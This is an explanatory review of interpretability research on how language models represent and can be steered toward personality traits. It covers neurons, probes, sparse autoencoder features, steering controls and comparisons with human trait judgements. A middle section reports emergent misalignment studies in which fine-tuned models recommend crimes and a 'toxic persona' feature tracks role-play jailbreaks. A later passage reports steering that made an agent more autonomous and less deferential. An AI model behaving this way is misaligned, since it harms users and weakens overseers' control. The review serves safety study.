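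The neurons identified as trait neurons may also depend on the topic of conversation. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) used the questions from Deng and colleagues to count these neurons separately by topic, and found that their distribution across early, middle and late layers varied between topics. This fits the idea that people express the same trait differently in different situations, but it could also mean that the method selects neurons for the topics themselves.

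### Recognising what a statement is about

Harada and Hamada studied the narrower question of how a model represents the traits as concepts. In the sorting task described earlier, the model had to name the trait that a questionnaire statement belongs to, and a linear probe had to identify the same trait from the activation of the prompt's last token. Because they had only 60 statements, they trained each probe on 59 and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every statement.

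How well the probes worked a fifth of the way through the layers hardly depended on model size. Models with 2 or 3 billion parameters showed nearly the same pattern as larger ones from the same families.

The most selective neurons in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, meaning the 1,000 with the highest average precision for each trait, clustered elsewhere, in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19. The sets for different traits overlapped far less than random sets would. The scoring method makes low overlap likely, though, because a neuron that ranks the extraversion statements highest can't also rank the agreeableness statements highest.

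For the main experiment, Harada and Hamada intervened in layer 16, where the probe was most accurate. They set the 30% of neurons most selective for a new trait to the 99th percentile of their values, and the 30% most selective for the correct trait to the 1st percentile. Raising the first group alone shifted many predictions to the new trait, whereas lowering the second mostly scattered them among the other traits.

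The model's own answers moved far less than the probe's predictions, even when the researchers changed neurons across the whole network. This gap is not very surprising, because the probe read the activations at the layer where the researchers had just changed them, while the written answer depended on all the later layers. The researchers also used the same 60 statements to choose the neurons and to test the intervention. With hundreds of thousands of neurons and 12 statements per trait, some neurons will order the statements well by luck. The study did not test new statements, which would show how many of the selected neurons are useful beyond this questionnaire, or change a random 30% of neurons, which would show how much of the effect depends on choosing the right ones.

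The scoring also ranks neurons that respond to the subject of a statement above neurons that track the level of a trait. The questionnaire contains "Is outgoing, sociable" and "Tends to be quiet", and the correct label for both is extraversion. A neuron that rose with the level of extraversion would respond to the first and not the second, so it would get a mediocre score. The best neuron by this measure responds to both, so it detects the subject of sociability. A very reserved model could have such neurons, just as a shy person can tell which statements are about shyness. Harada and Hamada accept this distinction and describe their subject as the recognition of psychological concepts, not behaviour.

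### What a sparse autoencoder does

Individual neurons are hard to name partly because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to describe each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large collection. Its first step, encoding, turns the activation h into a list f of feature activations:

f = TopK(W_enc · h + b_enc)

The matrix W_enc has one row for every feature, and b_enc is a list of constants. TopK keeps the k largest results and sets the others to zero (some autoencoders achieve sparsity in other ways). The second step, decoding, tries to rebuild the activation from the few features that remain:

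ĥ = W_dec · f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts both matrices and the constants to make ĥ as close as possible to h. The concepts that the features represent are not specified in advance.

A toy example shows why this can help. The activations have two entries, and three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The constants are zero, and encoding uses the same directions as decoding. The activation (1.2, 1.6) gives the features scores of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. If k is 1, only the third score is kept, and decoding gives 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). A single feature therefore describes the activation completely, even though both of its entries are nonzero.

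Researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, or by having a language model read them. The name may describe when the feature is active without predicting what happens when more of it is added. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined a feature in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model whose top texts were disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its replies to questions about its identity. Adding the feature should have produced more of them, but at a moderate strength the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher. Only a minority of these replies were fully coherent. At twice that strength, the disclaimers disappeared.

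### One sparse feature per trait

Zhang and colleagues looked for a single feature for each of the Big Five traits in an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to reason. A language model and three experts matched suitable categories, from a list of 100 kinds of everyday situations, to each trait's six facets, which are narrower components such as altruism or modesty. The language model then wrote 500 pairs of reactions per trait. In one pair, someone needs reassurance after a break-up. The agreeable reaction is to offer "warm, empathetic support", and the disagreeable one is to focus on practical matters.

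A feature counted as active in a reaction if it was active on at least one token. To become a candidate, it had to be active in at least 80 more reactions on one side than on the other, and in at least a fifth of the reactions on one side. These thresholds alone were a poor guide to whether a feature influenced behaviour. One feature was active in 88% of the highly conscientious reactions and 10% of the others, but adding or subtracting it hardly changed the model's replies.

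Zhang and colleagues therefore steered the model with each candidate feature at seven strengths while it answered six questions about the trait, such as how it would behave if someone needed help. For each question, an LLM judge assessed whether the replies were coherent and moved clearly from one end of the trait to the other. A feature passed if its replies to at least one of the six questions were judged to meet both criteria. This rule is lenient, because a useless feature would have a 47% chance of passing if the judge wrongly accepted it on 10% of questions and the errors were independent.

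A psychologist reviewed the features that passed, and a separate check supports the need for that review. In the check, the LLM judge accepted 286 of 723 candidates, and a panel of three psychologists accepted 138. Only 103 candidates were accepted by both, so the panel rejected nearly two thirds of the judge's choices.

The next tests didn't depend on the same judgements. The paraphrase test counted how often each feature was active in reworded reactions. The scenario test used Lee and colleagues' TRAIT benchmark. The model had to explain its advice and then choose an option, and its score was the share of its valid answers that were high-trait options.

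| Trait | Gap in activation counts, original text | Gap after paraphrasing | Score without steering | Steered up | Steered down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 157 | 160 | 0.705 | 0.785 | 0.628 |
| Conscientiousness | 316 | 329 | 0.870 | 0.904 | 0.829 |
| Extraversion | 319 | 298 | 0.446 | 0.661 | 0.397 |
| Neuroticism | 274 | 151 | 0.212 | 0.441 | 0.102 |
| Openness | 132 | 95 | 0.521 | 0.544 | 0.516 |

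Scores for extraversion and neuroticism changed substantially, and at least 94% of the answers remained valid for every trait in both directions. For these two traits, a single direction among tens of thousands had a real effect on the model's advice in situations that were not part of the search. The changes in openness, a rise of 0.022 and a fall of 0.005, could easily be noise, since the standard error of a score near 0.52 would be about 0.016 if all of the roughly 1,000 TRAIT questions for that trait were used.

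The paraphrase test is also easier than it sounds, because the paraphrase still uses words for kindness. The new version of the break-up reaction replaces warm, empathetic support with "gentle, understanding encouragement". A feature could pass by responding to such synonyms, even if it failed to detect kindness in a reaction that doesn't use them.

The tokens that most strongly activate the features partly support this worry. The agreeableness feature often peaks on words such as "gently" and "empathy", and the extraversion feature on "energy" and "enthusiasm". The openness feature peaks on "unconventional", but also on "conventional" and "traditional", so it may track discussion of convention more than a taste for novelty. That could explain why it influences the model's choices so little.

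Zhang and colleagues listed the three tokens in each highly conscientious reaction on which the conscientiousness feature was most active, and 86% of these tokens were full stops. The feature was active in 347 of the 500 highly conscientious reactions but only 31 of the others. Punctuation can't explain this difference, because the other reactions normally end with a full stop too. The feature is probably responding, at the full stop, to the meaning of the sentence before it.

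### Comparison with dense directions

Zhang and colleagues compared their features with a persona prompt and with dense directions, computed by subtracting average activations. When the dense direction for neuroticism was used to raise the trait, only 14% of the answers were valid, and in one case the model wrote more than 20 times that it felt stuck. For extraversion and conscientiousness, the score fell whether the dense direction was used to raise or lower the trait.

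For the other two traits, the dense directions had a larger effect than the sparse features. Agreeableness moved to 0.807 and 0.422, with about 99% of answers valid, and openness to 0.614 and 0.352, with at least 94% valid. The persona prompt also moved openness, to 0.616 and 0.403. The scenarios can therefore detect a change in openness, so the weak result in the table is a failure of the feature. The sparse features were more reliable overall, but the comparison used only one strength for the dense directions, and a lower strength might have avoided the collapse on neuroticism. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite a broader benchmark in which simple baselines steered models better than sparse features did.

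The choice of features isn't settled either. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) used a set of features for each end of a trait, all from layer 19 of the same DeepSeek model. Zhang and colleagues chose five features from layers 6 to 13.

Zhang and colleagues did not include random features in their comparisons. Steering with, say, 50 random features at matched strengths would show how often, by chance, a score rises with steering in one direction and falls with steering in the other. This control would matter little for extraversion, where the shift is large, but it could show whether there is any effect on openness at all.

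### Effects on social tasks

A random baseline would be even more useful for the last experiment, which applied the same five features while the model worked through social scripts. The researchers measured the model's accuracy on social abilities such as teamwork and managing anger. If a feature corresponds to a trait, applying it should raise accuracy on abilities that the trait improves in people and lower accuracy on those it impairs.

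Zhang and colleagues interpret some steering results as matching the advantages and disadvantages of personality traits that psychologists have found in people. Switching the extraversion feature from negative to positive steering raised accuracy on expressive skill from 41% to 52% and lowered accuracy on managing details from 57% to 41%. Conscientiousness steering raised accuracy on managing responsibilities from 45% to 62%.

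However, many of the changes rest on very few questions. With the extraversion feature, artistic skill rose from 46% to 62% to 77%, which matches 6, 8 and 10 correct answers out of 13. With the openness feature, accuracy on creative skill was 63% both without steering and with positive steering, although the paper describes a pronounced gain. Negative steering lowered it to 60%, probably a difference of one answer in 30. With the agreeableness feature, accuracy on managing anger fell from 52% to 29% under negative steering and didn't improve under positive steering. The tables also list only the abilities the researchers considered characteristic of each trait. Human personality research could explain many different patterns, so a match would be much more convincing if the predictions had been written down before the experiment.

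### Sparse features for a character

The best evidence that a few sparse features can track and control broad behaviour comes from research on misbehaviour, not on the Big Five. It is also rare evidence from inside a commercial model. The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) investigated why training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it behave badly in general. For instance, after fine-tuning on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

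Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, with 64 features active per token. They gave the original and fine-tuned models the same 44 prompts and selected the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. They then steered the original model with each of these features and kept the ten that produced the most malicious or unethical answers while leaving at least 90% of the text coherent. Subtracting the same features from the fine-tuned models reduced the misbehaviour.

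The strongest of the ten features is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it activates on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions), especially those that ask the model to play an unrestrained character. Its peak activation was higher on such a prompt than on a harmless one 96% of the time, and higher than on other kinds of jailbreak 93% of the time. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature and interpret it as a simulated character with consistent traits rather than a single trait. Several of the other features concern sarcasm.

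This interpretation explains how training on one narrow topic could change a model's behaviour on others. A model that learned to imitate villains during pre-training can predict bad car advice better by imitating one again, and that imitation would also affect its answers about money and power. One experiment directly supports the idea that imitation improves prediction. Adding the toxic persona feature to the original model, without any training, made it better at predicting the bad answers in every incorrect-advice dataset and worse at predicting the good answers in almost all of the correct-advice datasets.

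The feature's activation also rose before misbehaviour appeared, and few trait correlates have been tested for this kind of early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, activation rose noticeably with only 5% bad examples, while the models still scored zero for misbehaviour. Misbehaviour appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. Among the models in the main comparison, the change in this feature alone correctly separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

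However, the toxic persona feature was not very active in some models that became mildly incoherent and gave bad answers after training on text written by people. Different features also produced different kinds of misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, whereas one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. No single feature matched the full pattern of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model.

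Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters and added the missing control. From the features whose activation had changed most, they chose 126 whose descriptions seemed relevant, such as ones for jailbreaks, manipulation or mockery. Of these, 25 made a well-behaved model misbehave. The strongest, a feature for harmful jailbreak characters in the largest model, led to misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

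As a control, Vetter and colleagues drew 50 random features per model from the same pool of strongly changed features. In the three models for which they report the comparison, the random features produced misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features. Merely disturbing the network therefore does not explain the effect, and the descriptions contain information about what a feature does, even though four out of five chosen features failed.

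Features that could cause a behaviour were also not always necessary for it. The features that best induced misbehaviour in two of the models did not reliably suppress it in their fine-tuned versions, presumably because the fine-tuning had worked through other features. A larger change in activation also did not mean a stronger effect under steering, so a search for trait features based on activation differences alone will probably return mostly features with little influence on what the model writes.

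## Whether traits are arranged inside the model as people arrange them

Finding separate directions for kindness and carefulness doesn't show how the two are related. People firmly expect a kind person to be friendly and a lazy one to be careless, and psychologists call such shared expectations an implicit personality theory. Raters may choose different trait words for the same person, but they largely agree on which traits go together. If a model has learned the same expectations from text, its trait directions should be related in similar ways. Suh and colleagues looked for this pattern in the log-probabilities of adjectives, but researchers can also look for it in the model's activations.

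### Comparing two tables of relations

A person's rating is a single number and a trait direction is a list of thousands, so they can't be compared directly. Neuroscientists face the same difficulty when they compare a brain with a computer model. *Representational geometry* explains that a direct comparison requires them to work out which neuron corresponds to which unit, which usually takes a separate experiment. Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem. Researchers make a table for each system that records the similarity between its responses to every pair of items, then correlate the two tables. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes the most basic version, in which each entry is the dissimilarity between the activity patterns for two stimuli.

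Take three traits: kind, friendly and careful. For people, a researcher collects ratings of many characters and correlates the ratings on one trait with those on another. For the model, the researcher correlates the entries of two trait directions. Suppose the results are:

| Pair of traits | People's ratings | Model's directions |
|---|---|---|
| Kind and friendly | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Kind and careful | 0.3 | 0.2 |
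| Friendly and careful | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The Mantel correlation, here 0.996, is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of numbers, with each pair of traits counted once. It measures whether the same pairs are relatively close or distant in both systems, not whether the relations are equally strong, so halving all the model's values would not lower it.

A standard significance test assumes independent data points, but every trait appears in several pairs. Researchers therefore shuffle the trait labels in one table and recalculate the correlation. Swapping "friendly" and "careful" in the model's table changes its column to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and the Mantel correlation drops to −0.05. Three traits have only six possible orders, so even the best match would occur by chance one time in six. With hundreds of traits, a close match by chance is extremely unlikely.

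### A comparison across 385 trait scales

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, using about 77 million human ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. The ratings came from an online quiz in which volunteers rate characters such as Hermione Granger on scales such as cowardly to brave. When the researchers split the raters randomly into halves and made a table of ratings from each half, the two tables correlated at 0.998, so noise in the ratings hardly limits how well a model could match them.

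Geng and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters. For each scale, another model wrote ten situations in which people at opposite poles would act differently, without mentioning either pole. Qwen then responded in character, following prompts such as "You are Petyr Baelish from Game of Thrones, known for being cunning". Each pole had five characters, and Qwen gave three replies as each character to each situation, making 150 replies per pole. An LLM judge discarded replies that didn't clearly express the requested pole. The researchers averaged the activations at layer 20 over each pole's remaining replies and subtracted one average from the other. This gave usable directions for 385 scales.

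The filter made some mistakes. Four people read a sample of 100 replies, and in their view, 79% of the ones the judge had kept expressed the intended pole and 6% expressed the opposite one. Random mistakes of this kind would make the match with the human table look worse than it is.

The Mantel correlation over all 73,920 pairs of scales was 0.765. In 10,000 shuffles of the labels, the correlations averaged almost exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Most individual scales also matched well, and the median scale's relations to all other scales in the model correlated at 0.80 with the human ones. The best match was empath–psychopath, at 0.92. Among the worst were Coke–Pepsi (0.10) and activist–nonpartisan (−0.14), where people's ratings probably don't reflect a clear trait.

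A model could reproduce much of the human arrangement just by giving synonyms similar directions. To test this, Geng and colleagues linked all scales whose human ratings had a correlation of at least 0.8, positive or negative, and removed every pair within a linked group. The correlation over the remaining 58,623 pairs was 0.708, so the model's directions also reflect how people relate clearly different traits.

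A more serious concern is that the researchers picked the characters with the highest and lowest human ratings on each scale. If people rate a character as both kind and calm, that character may be used for both scales. The two directions will then be similar partly because the model was playing the same character, whether or not it associates kindness with calm. This overlap must have been common, because 877 characters filled 3,850 places (ten for each of 385 scales), an average of more than four scales per character. The human ratings therefore influenced the model's table as well.

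Geng and colleagues also tried prompts that left out either the character names or the trait words. On the 220 scales for which every type of prompt worked, the results were:

| What the prompt named | Mantel correlation |
|---|---|
| Trait only | 0.635 |
| Character only | 0.707 |
| Character and trait | 0.775 |

Names without trait words produced a closer match than trait words without names. This may be because the selected characters already reflect how people arrange traits, although names may also help the model to act a part more vividly. The figure of 0.635, obtained without names, is therefore the safest estimate of what the model itself has learned about the relations among traits. It is still a strong match, but it covers a narrower range of traits because, without a character to play, Qwen produced too few usable replies for the harmful pole on 18 of 54 morally loaded scales.

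### Competence and warmth

Geng and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation among the 385 directions. The first component, competence, accounts for 37% of the variance and includes scales such as knowledgeable–ignorant, diligent–lazy and precise–vague. The second, warmth, accounts for 22% and includes scales such as warm–cold, kind–cruel and cheery–grumpy. No other component reaches 10%. In 1968 Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues found a social and an intellectual dimension in people's judgements of trait words. Later psychologists renamed these dimensions warmth and competence.

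Two components carrying 59% of the variance don't reduce the model's picture of personality to two numbers. Another way to count dimensions is the participation ratio:

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along component i. If n components had equal variance and the rest had none, the ratio would be n. For these directions it is 5.16, and reaching 90% of the variance takes 21 components. The same data therefore support an answer of two, five or 21 dimensions, depending on the criterion. Lu and colleagues likewise needed relatively few dimensions to describe most of the variation among the roles their models played.

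Competence alone doesn't explain the match with people, because the Mantel correlation was still 0.614 after Geng and colleagues removed the first component from every direction. But warmth and competence each have a flattering end and an unflattering one, and Rosenberg's two dimensions both contrasted good qualities with bad ones. A model that represented little more than which trait words are compliments could therefore reproduce a good part of the human table. Removing both components, or comparing only traits that people consider equally desirable, would show how much of the finer structure the model shares with people.

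### Reading characters from their dialogue

The directions came from replies to invented situations. To see whether they apply to other text, Geng and colleagues gave Qwen the quoted lines of 256 characters, at least 300 words for each. They had not used any of these characters as examples when building the directions. For each character, the researchers averaged Qwen's activations over the lines and correlated the result with each of the 385 directions. This gave a profile to compare with people's ratings of that character.

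The median correlation between the two profiles was 0.33 over all scales, and the correlation was positive for 95% of characters. On the 195 scales where the model's relations best matched people's, the median was 0.40. The correlation for Michael Corleone in *The Godfather* was 0.77. The lines contained almost no explicit trait words, so the model can't have succeeded by matching vocabulary.

Some of this agreement may have nothing to do with the individual character. If most characters in the quiz are fairly competent, and the activations for any dialogue lean towards competence, nearly every correlation will be positive. The researchers' test, which shuffles the trait labels, would not reveal this, but comparing each character's profile with people's ratings of other characters would.

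The errors in the profiles suggest that they follow how a character talks, which can differ from what the character is like. Little John, Robin Hood's companion, speaks bluntly, and his lines gave a cold and self-interested profile, although people rate him as warm. Aladdin's clever talk made him look studious and disciplined, but people see him as a spontaneous goof-off. Denny Crane, the ageing lawyer in *Boston Legal*, speaks with confidence and came out as focused and precise, but the character is absent-minded and in decline. A model that recognised these characters from their lines and recalled their reputations would be unlikely to make such mistakes. Trait readings taken from a chat model's own replies could have the same limitation, so a confident tone could be misread as competence.

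### One personality direction or many

Studies of smaller sets of traits seem to differ on whether a model has a single personality direction, several independent ones, or several that overlap. Frising and Balcells found nearly perpendicular directions for the Big Five traits. They contrast this result with *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky, 2024), which they read as positing "a single global personality direction".

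Allbert and colleagues computed a separate "personality direction vector" for each of 179 traits, rather than one for personality as a whole. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model prompts for the traits, such as an instruction to be "deeply introverted", along with 1,500 ordinary requests. For each trait, they subtracted the average activation under a neutral prompt from the average under the trait prompt. Traits with similar meanings had similar directions. When the researchers sorted the traits into 20 groups, "altruistic", "compassionate", "empathetic" and "sympathetic" formed a group of their own. However, the method wrongly grouped "homebody" with "outgoing" and "sociable".

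The principal components that Allbert and colleagues found resemble those that Geng and colleagues found two years later in a different model. The first runs from "neglectful" and "irresponsible" to "strategic thinker" and "planner", and the second from "amiable" and "outgoing" to "unsympathetic" and "loner". These look much like competence and warmth, although Allbert and colleagues did not compare them with human ratings.

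Besides fitting trait scores, Frising and Balcells calculated, for each trait, the direction along which the activations varied most, regardless of the scores. These directions tended to point the same way, which is the paper's case for a single direction. But the similarity is unsurprising, because each calculation used the same characters' activations, only grouped differently. The shared direction could reflect the style of the descriptions as easily as personality, and adding it to the activations did not reliably change the model's answers.

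There is better evidence that trait directions overlap. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) computed a direction for each Big Five trait from the difference in average activations between dialogues showing high and low levels of it, which Li and colleagues had generated. The directions for extraversion and openness had a cosine similarity of 0.68, and those for agreeableness and neuroticism −0.55. Only extraversion and conscientiousness were almost perpendicular, at 0.04. *PERSONA* (2026) found strongly negative similarities between opposite traits, but also a positive one between "nervous" and "careless". It attributes this to texts in which anxious people are distracted or clumsy.

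Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of traits. Psychologists developed the Big Five by looking for broad dimensions that are fairly independent of one another, so the directions for those five traits should overlap less than the directions for 385 everyday scales. The choice of traits also affects the principal components. Allbert and colleagues included words such as "murderous", "torturous" and "cannibalistic", and their fifth component is mostly about violence and abuse.

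The choice of baseline also affects how similar traits appear. Suppose that the first number in an activation rises whenever the model plays any character, and the second rises with kindness. Compared with a neutral prompt, a kind character might have the direction (5, 1) and a cruel one (5, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.92, even though the traits are opposites, because both directions mostly represent playing a character. Centring, which means subtracting the average of all the directions, leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a similarity of −1. A study that compares traits with a neutral prompt without centring could easily find what looks like a single personality direction. Geng and colleagues compared opposite poles, which cancels most of what the two have in common, and centring their directions changed the Mantel correlation by less than 0.001.

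Even with the same traits and baseline, regression and subtraction can give different answers. Imagine ten characters whose activations consist of one number for kindness and one for calmness, each either 1 or −1:

| Character type | Number of characters | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Kind and calm | 4 | (1, 1) |
| Kind and nervous | 1 | (1, −1) |
| Cruel and calm | 1 | (−1, 1) |
| Cruel and nervous | 4 | (−1, −1) |

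Subtracting the average of the cruel characters from that of the kind ones gives (2, 1.2). Subtracting the nervous average from the calm one gives (1.2, 2). These two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.88 because most kind characters in this group are also calm. Regression finds which number predicts each trait once the other number is taken into account, so it gives (1, 0) for kindness and (0, 1) for calmness, which are perpendicular. Both results are correct, but they differ because regression removes the effect of the traits occurring together.

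This helps to explain why Frising and Balcells, who used regression, found little overlap, while Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, who used subtraction, found a lot. The two studies also used different models and texts, which probably contributed to the difference. Researchers can also produce perpendicular directions on purpose. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) trains its five trait probes one after another, accounting each time for the changes made by the earlier ones, and the resulting directions overlap little. The angle between two trait directions therefore depends partly on the method, so a single figure for it isn't enough to show how a model organises personality.

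### What a matching arrangement implies

Geng and colleagues provide good evidence that one 7-billion-parameter model has learned how people group traits. They suspect that any system trained on enough human language would learn the same structure, but have not tested a second model.

The match does not show that the model is warm or competent. Each direction is the difference between two sets of replies that the model was instructed to give, and the calculation doesn't use the activations of its default character, so a friendly model and a hostile one could have identical tables.

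It also doesn't show that the model relies on this structure when it writes, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. If the model does, pushing one trait up should move related traits in the way people would expect. In people, agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism tend to go together, as do extraversion and openness. Blas and colleagues tested 13 of their 14 models for this pattern by steering each trait up and down and checking whether the others moved accordingly. Only 46% of the comparisons matched the pattern, and no model matched it completely. Agreeableness and conscientiousness moved together in ten models, but neuroticism and conscientiousness moved in opposite directions in only one.

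That result is less negative than it sounds, because a comparison counted as a match only if all four correlations had the right sign. If the signs were independent coin tosses, about 6% of comparisons would match. The signs probably aren't independent, so the true chance level is hard to determine, but the model's behaviour may well follow the human pattern to some extent.

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) made the five trait directions perpendicular to each other before steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The original openness direction had raised openness by 3.1 points on a five-point scale and lowered neuroticism by 3.5. The perpendicular version raised openness by 2.9 and lowered neuroticism by 3.0, so removing the overlap between the directions hardly separated the traits in the model's answers. The researchers suggest that steering moves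 the model along a broader social axis. But an LLM judge scored all five traits, and a judge that has learned people's expectations about which traits go together may rate a curious, enthusiastic answer as less neurotic even if nothing in it shows calm.

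## Changing the activations to test for cause

A probe can find a trait in an activation even if no later layer uses that information. To learn whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activation and see what happens to the text. The two methods can give different results. Harada and Hamada, for example, changed a probe's prediction much more easily than the model's answer.

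An invented model shows how this can happen. Its activations have three entries, and all three rise when a prompt asks for a warm reply. Later layers ignore the first entry and add up the other two:

warmth of the reply = second entry + third entry

A neutral prompt gives the activation (0, 0, 0) and a reply with a warmth of 0. A request for warmth gives (2, 1, 1) and a reply with a warmth of 2. A probe on the first entry separates the two prompts perfectly, but adding 2 to that entry doesn't change the reply. Adding 2 to the second entry makes the neutral reply as warm as the requested one.

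### Sufficiency and necessity

A direction is sufficient for a trait if adding it to the activations produces the trait, and necessary if removing it makes the trait disappear. In the invented model, the second entry is sufficient for warmth but not necessary. Setting it to zero after a request for warmth leaves (2, 0, 1), and the reply is still half as warm as it would otherwise be.

The usual way to remove a direction v from a real model is directional ablation, which subtracts the part of the activation that lies along v:

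h ← h − (h · u) u

Here u is v divided by its length. Afterwards, a reading of the activation along v gives zero.

Most studies of personality test only sufficiency. Many also steer with a negative strength, but this doesn't test necessity, because it can push an entry below zero instead of removing it. For example, subtracting 3 from the second entry of (2, 1, 1) gives (2, −2, 1) and lowers the warmth from 2 to −1, so the reply turns cold. Setting that entry to zero would only have halved the warmth.

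In *Not Neurotic Enough!*, Sheta compared adding a direction with directional ablation for the Big Five traits in small Llama models. Only adding a direction reliably raised and lowered all five traits, while ablation gave partial control at best. *The Steerable Self*, which seems to describe the same project, reports that adding the direction raised judges' scores by about 25% at the best layer and that ablation produced no reliable shift.

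These results suggest that the directions are sufficient but not necessary, though ablation may have had a weak effect for other reasons. A model that expresses little of a trait by default has little of it to remove. Setting the readings to 0 may also push the activation far outside its normal range. If a model's readings run from 10 in cold replies to 14 in warm ones, for example, replacing them with the average of 12 would be a cleaner way to remove the trait.

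### Controls for a steering experiment

An added vector can change a trait score for reasons unrelated to the trait. For example, a large enough vector in any direction makes text erratic, and a judge may rate erratic text as neurotic. Researchers can check for this by adding random vectors of the same length at the same layer.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) compared trait vectors with random ones in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, a study of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They added each trait vector once with a positive sign and once with a negative sign, and measured the difference between the two results. They did the same with eight random vectors per model. They counted a trait vector's effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average random effect, in the intended direction. For example,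 if the random effects averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, a trait vector would have to produce a difference of more than 0.7 points.

A real effect should also grow with the strength of steering and reverse when the sign changes. Blas and colleagues steered each trait up and down at ten evenly spaced strengths in 13 models. In 89% of the 130 series, a straight line explained at least 85% of the variation in the target trait's score. For traits they weren't steering, the figure was 41%. However, each series ended at the strength with the most extreme score, which leaves out any higher strengths at which the effect levelled off or reversed.

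The text also has to remain coherent. Blas and colleagues measured fluency with a classifier of grammatical acceptability, and stopped raising the steering strength when average fluency fell below 95% of its unsteered level. They also stopped if more than 5% of replies fell below 90% of that level, or if the replies repeated word for word for three steps.

Steering can produce text that is fluent but wrong. When Blas and colleagues added a vector for sadism while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was writing about *Finding Nemo*, the essay described Nemo's devoted father as "a master of manipulation and control". A judge that scores only the trait would rate this passage highly. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) warns that LLM judges may favour such caricatures over subtle, realistic expressions of a trait.

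Tests of unrelated abilities are needed because they can reveal this kind of damage. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, changing trait neurons sometimes lowered scores on school maths problems by dozens of points. *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation* compares prompting, fine-tuning and steering on benchmarks of general knowledge, agent tasks and social bias.

Researchers also need to measure spillover, the effect of a vector on traits it isn't meant to change. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) gives an example from a model that could search the web, run code or ask the user for help. The vector for persistence raised persistence by 0.52 standard deviations but autonomy by 1.29, so a researcher who measured only persistence would have concluded that the vector worked as intended. The vector for risk had the same effect on autonomy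 and raised the risk measure by only 0.40. All five vectors mainly made the model more autonomous and less deferential.

Blas and colleagues measured spillover as the average correlation between the target trait and the other four as the strength increased. This average was 0.4 in the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters and 0.7 in the one with 1.7 billion. These figures measure how steadily the other traits moved with the target, but not how far they moved.

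### Why a strong trait may barely move

Zeng and colleagues computed vectors for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits cover the behaviour of a clinician, a primary school teacher and an agent that carries out tasks, along with generic traits such as sarcasm and the Big Five. The researchers added each vector at strengths from 0 to 2.5, and gpt-oss-20b rated how strongly the replies expressed the trait, from 0 to 100. They then sorted the traits by two numbers, the score without steering and the average gain at the highest strength:

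- A trait is natural if it scores at least 70 without steering and gains no more than 10 points.
- A trait is steerable if it starts below 70, gains at least 10 points and tends to rise with the strength in at least one layer.
- A trait is intractable if it starts below 70 and gains no more than 10 points, or if the researchers can't obtain a usable vector.

| Domain | Number of traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable, natural, intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable, natural, intractable |
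|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10, 6, 1 | 10, 6, 1 |
| Generic | 19 | 16, 3, 0 | 7, 7, 4 |
| Teacher | 8 | 2, 6, 0 | 1, 7, 0 |
| Agent | 9 | 0, 9, 0 | 0, 9, 0 |

The counts for gpt-oss-20b leave out the trait evil, for which the model gave no high-trait replies. Moving the first threshold to 65 or 75 changed no labels, but moving the second to 5 or 15 changed up to ten labels per model.

Zeng and colleagues labelled all nine agent traits, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, "natural" in both models, because steering raised their scores by an average of only 3.8 and 2.4 points. They conclude that these traits are part of how the models work by default. That is plausible, but the small gains add little support, because a trait that scores 95 without steering can gain at most 5 points. It would be labelled "natural" even if the steering vector were random.

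Steering downwards avoids this ceiling. Zeng and colleagues used no negative strengths, but *PERSONA*, which built a vector for each end of the Big Five, did. GPT-4.1-mini rated the replies from 0 to 100:

| Trait | Strength −1 | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
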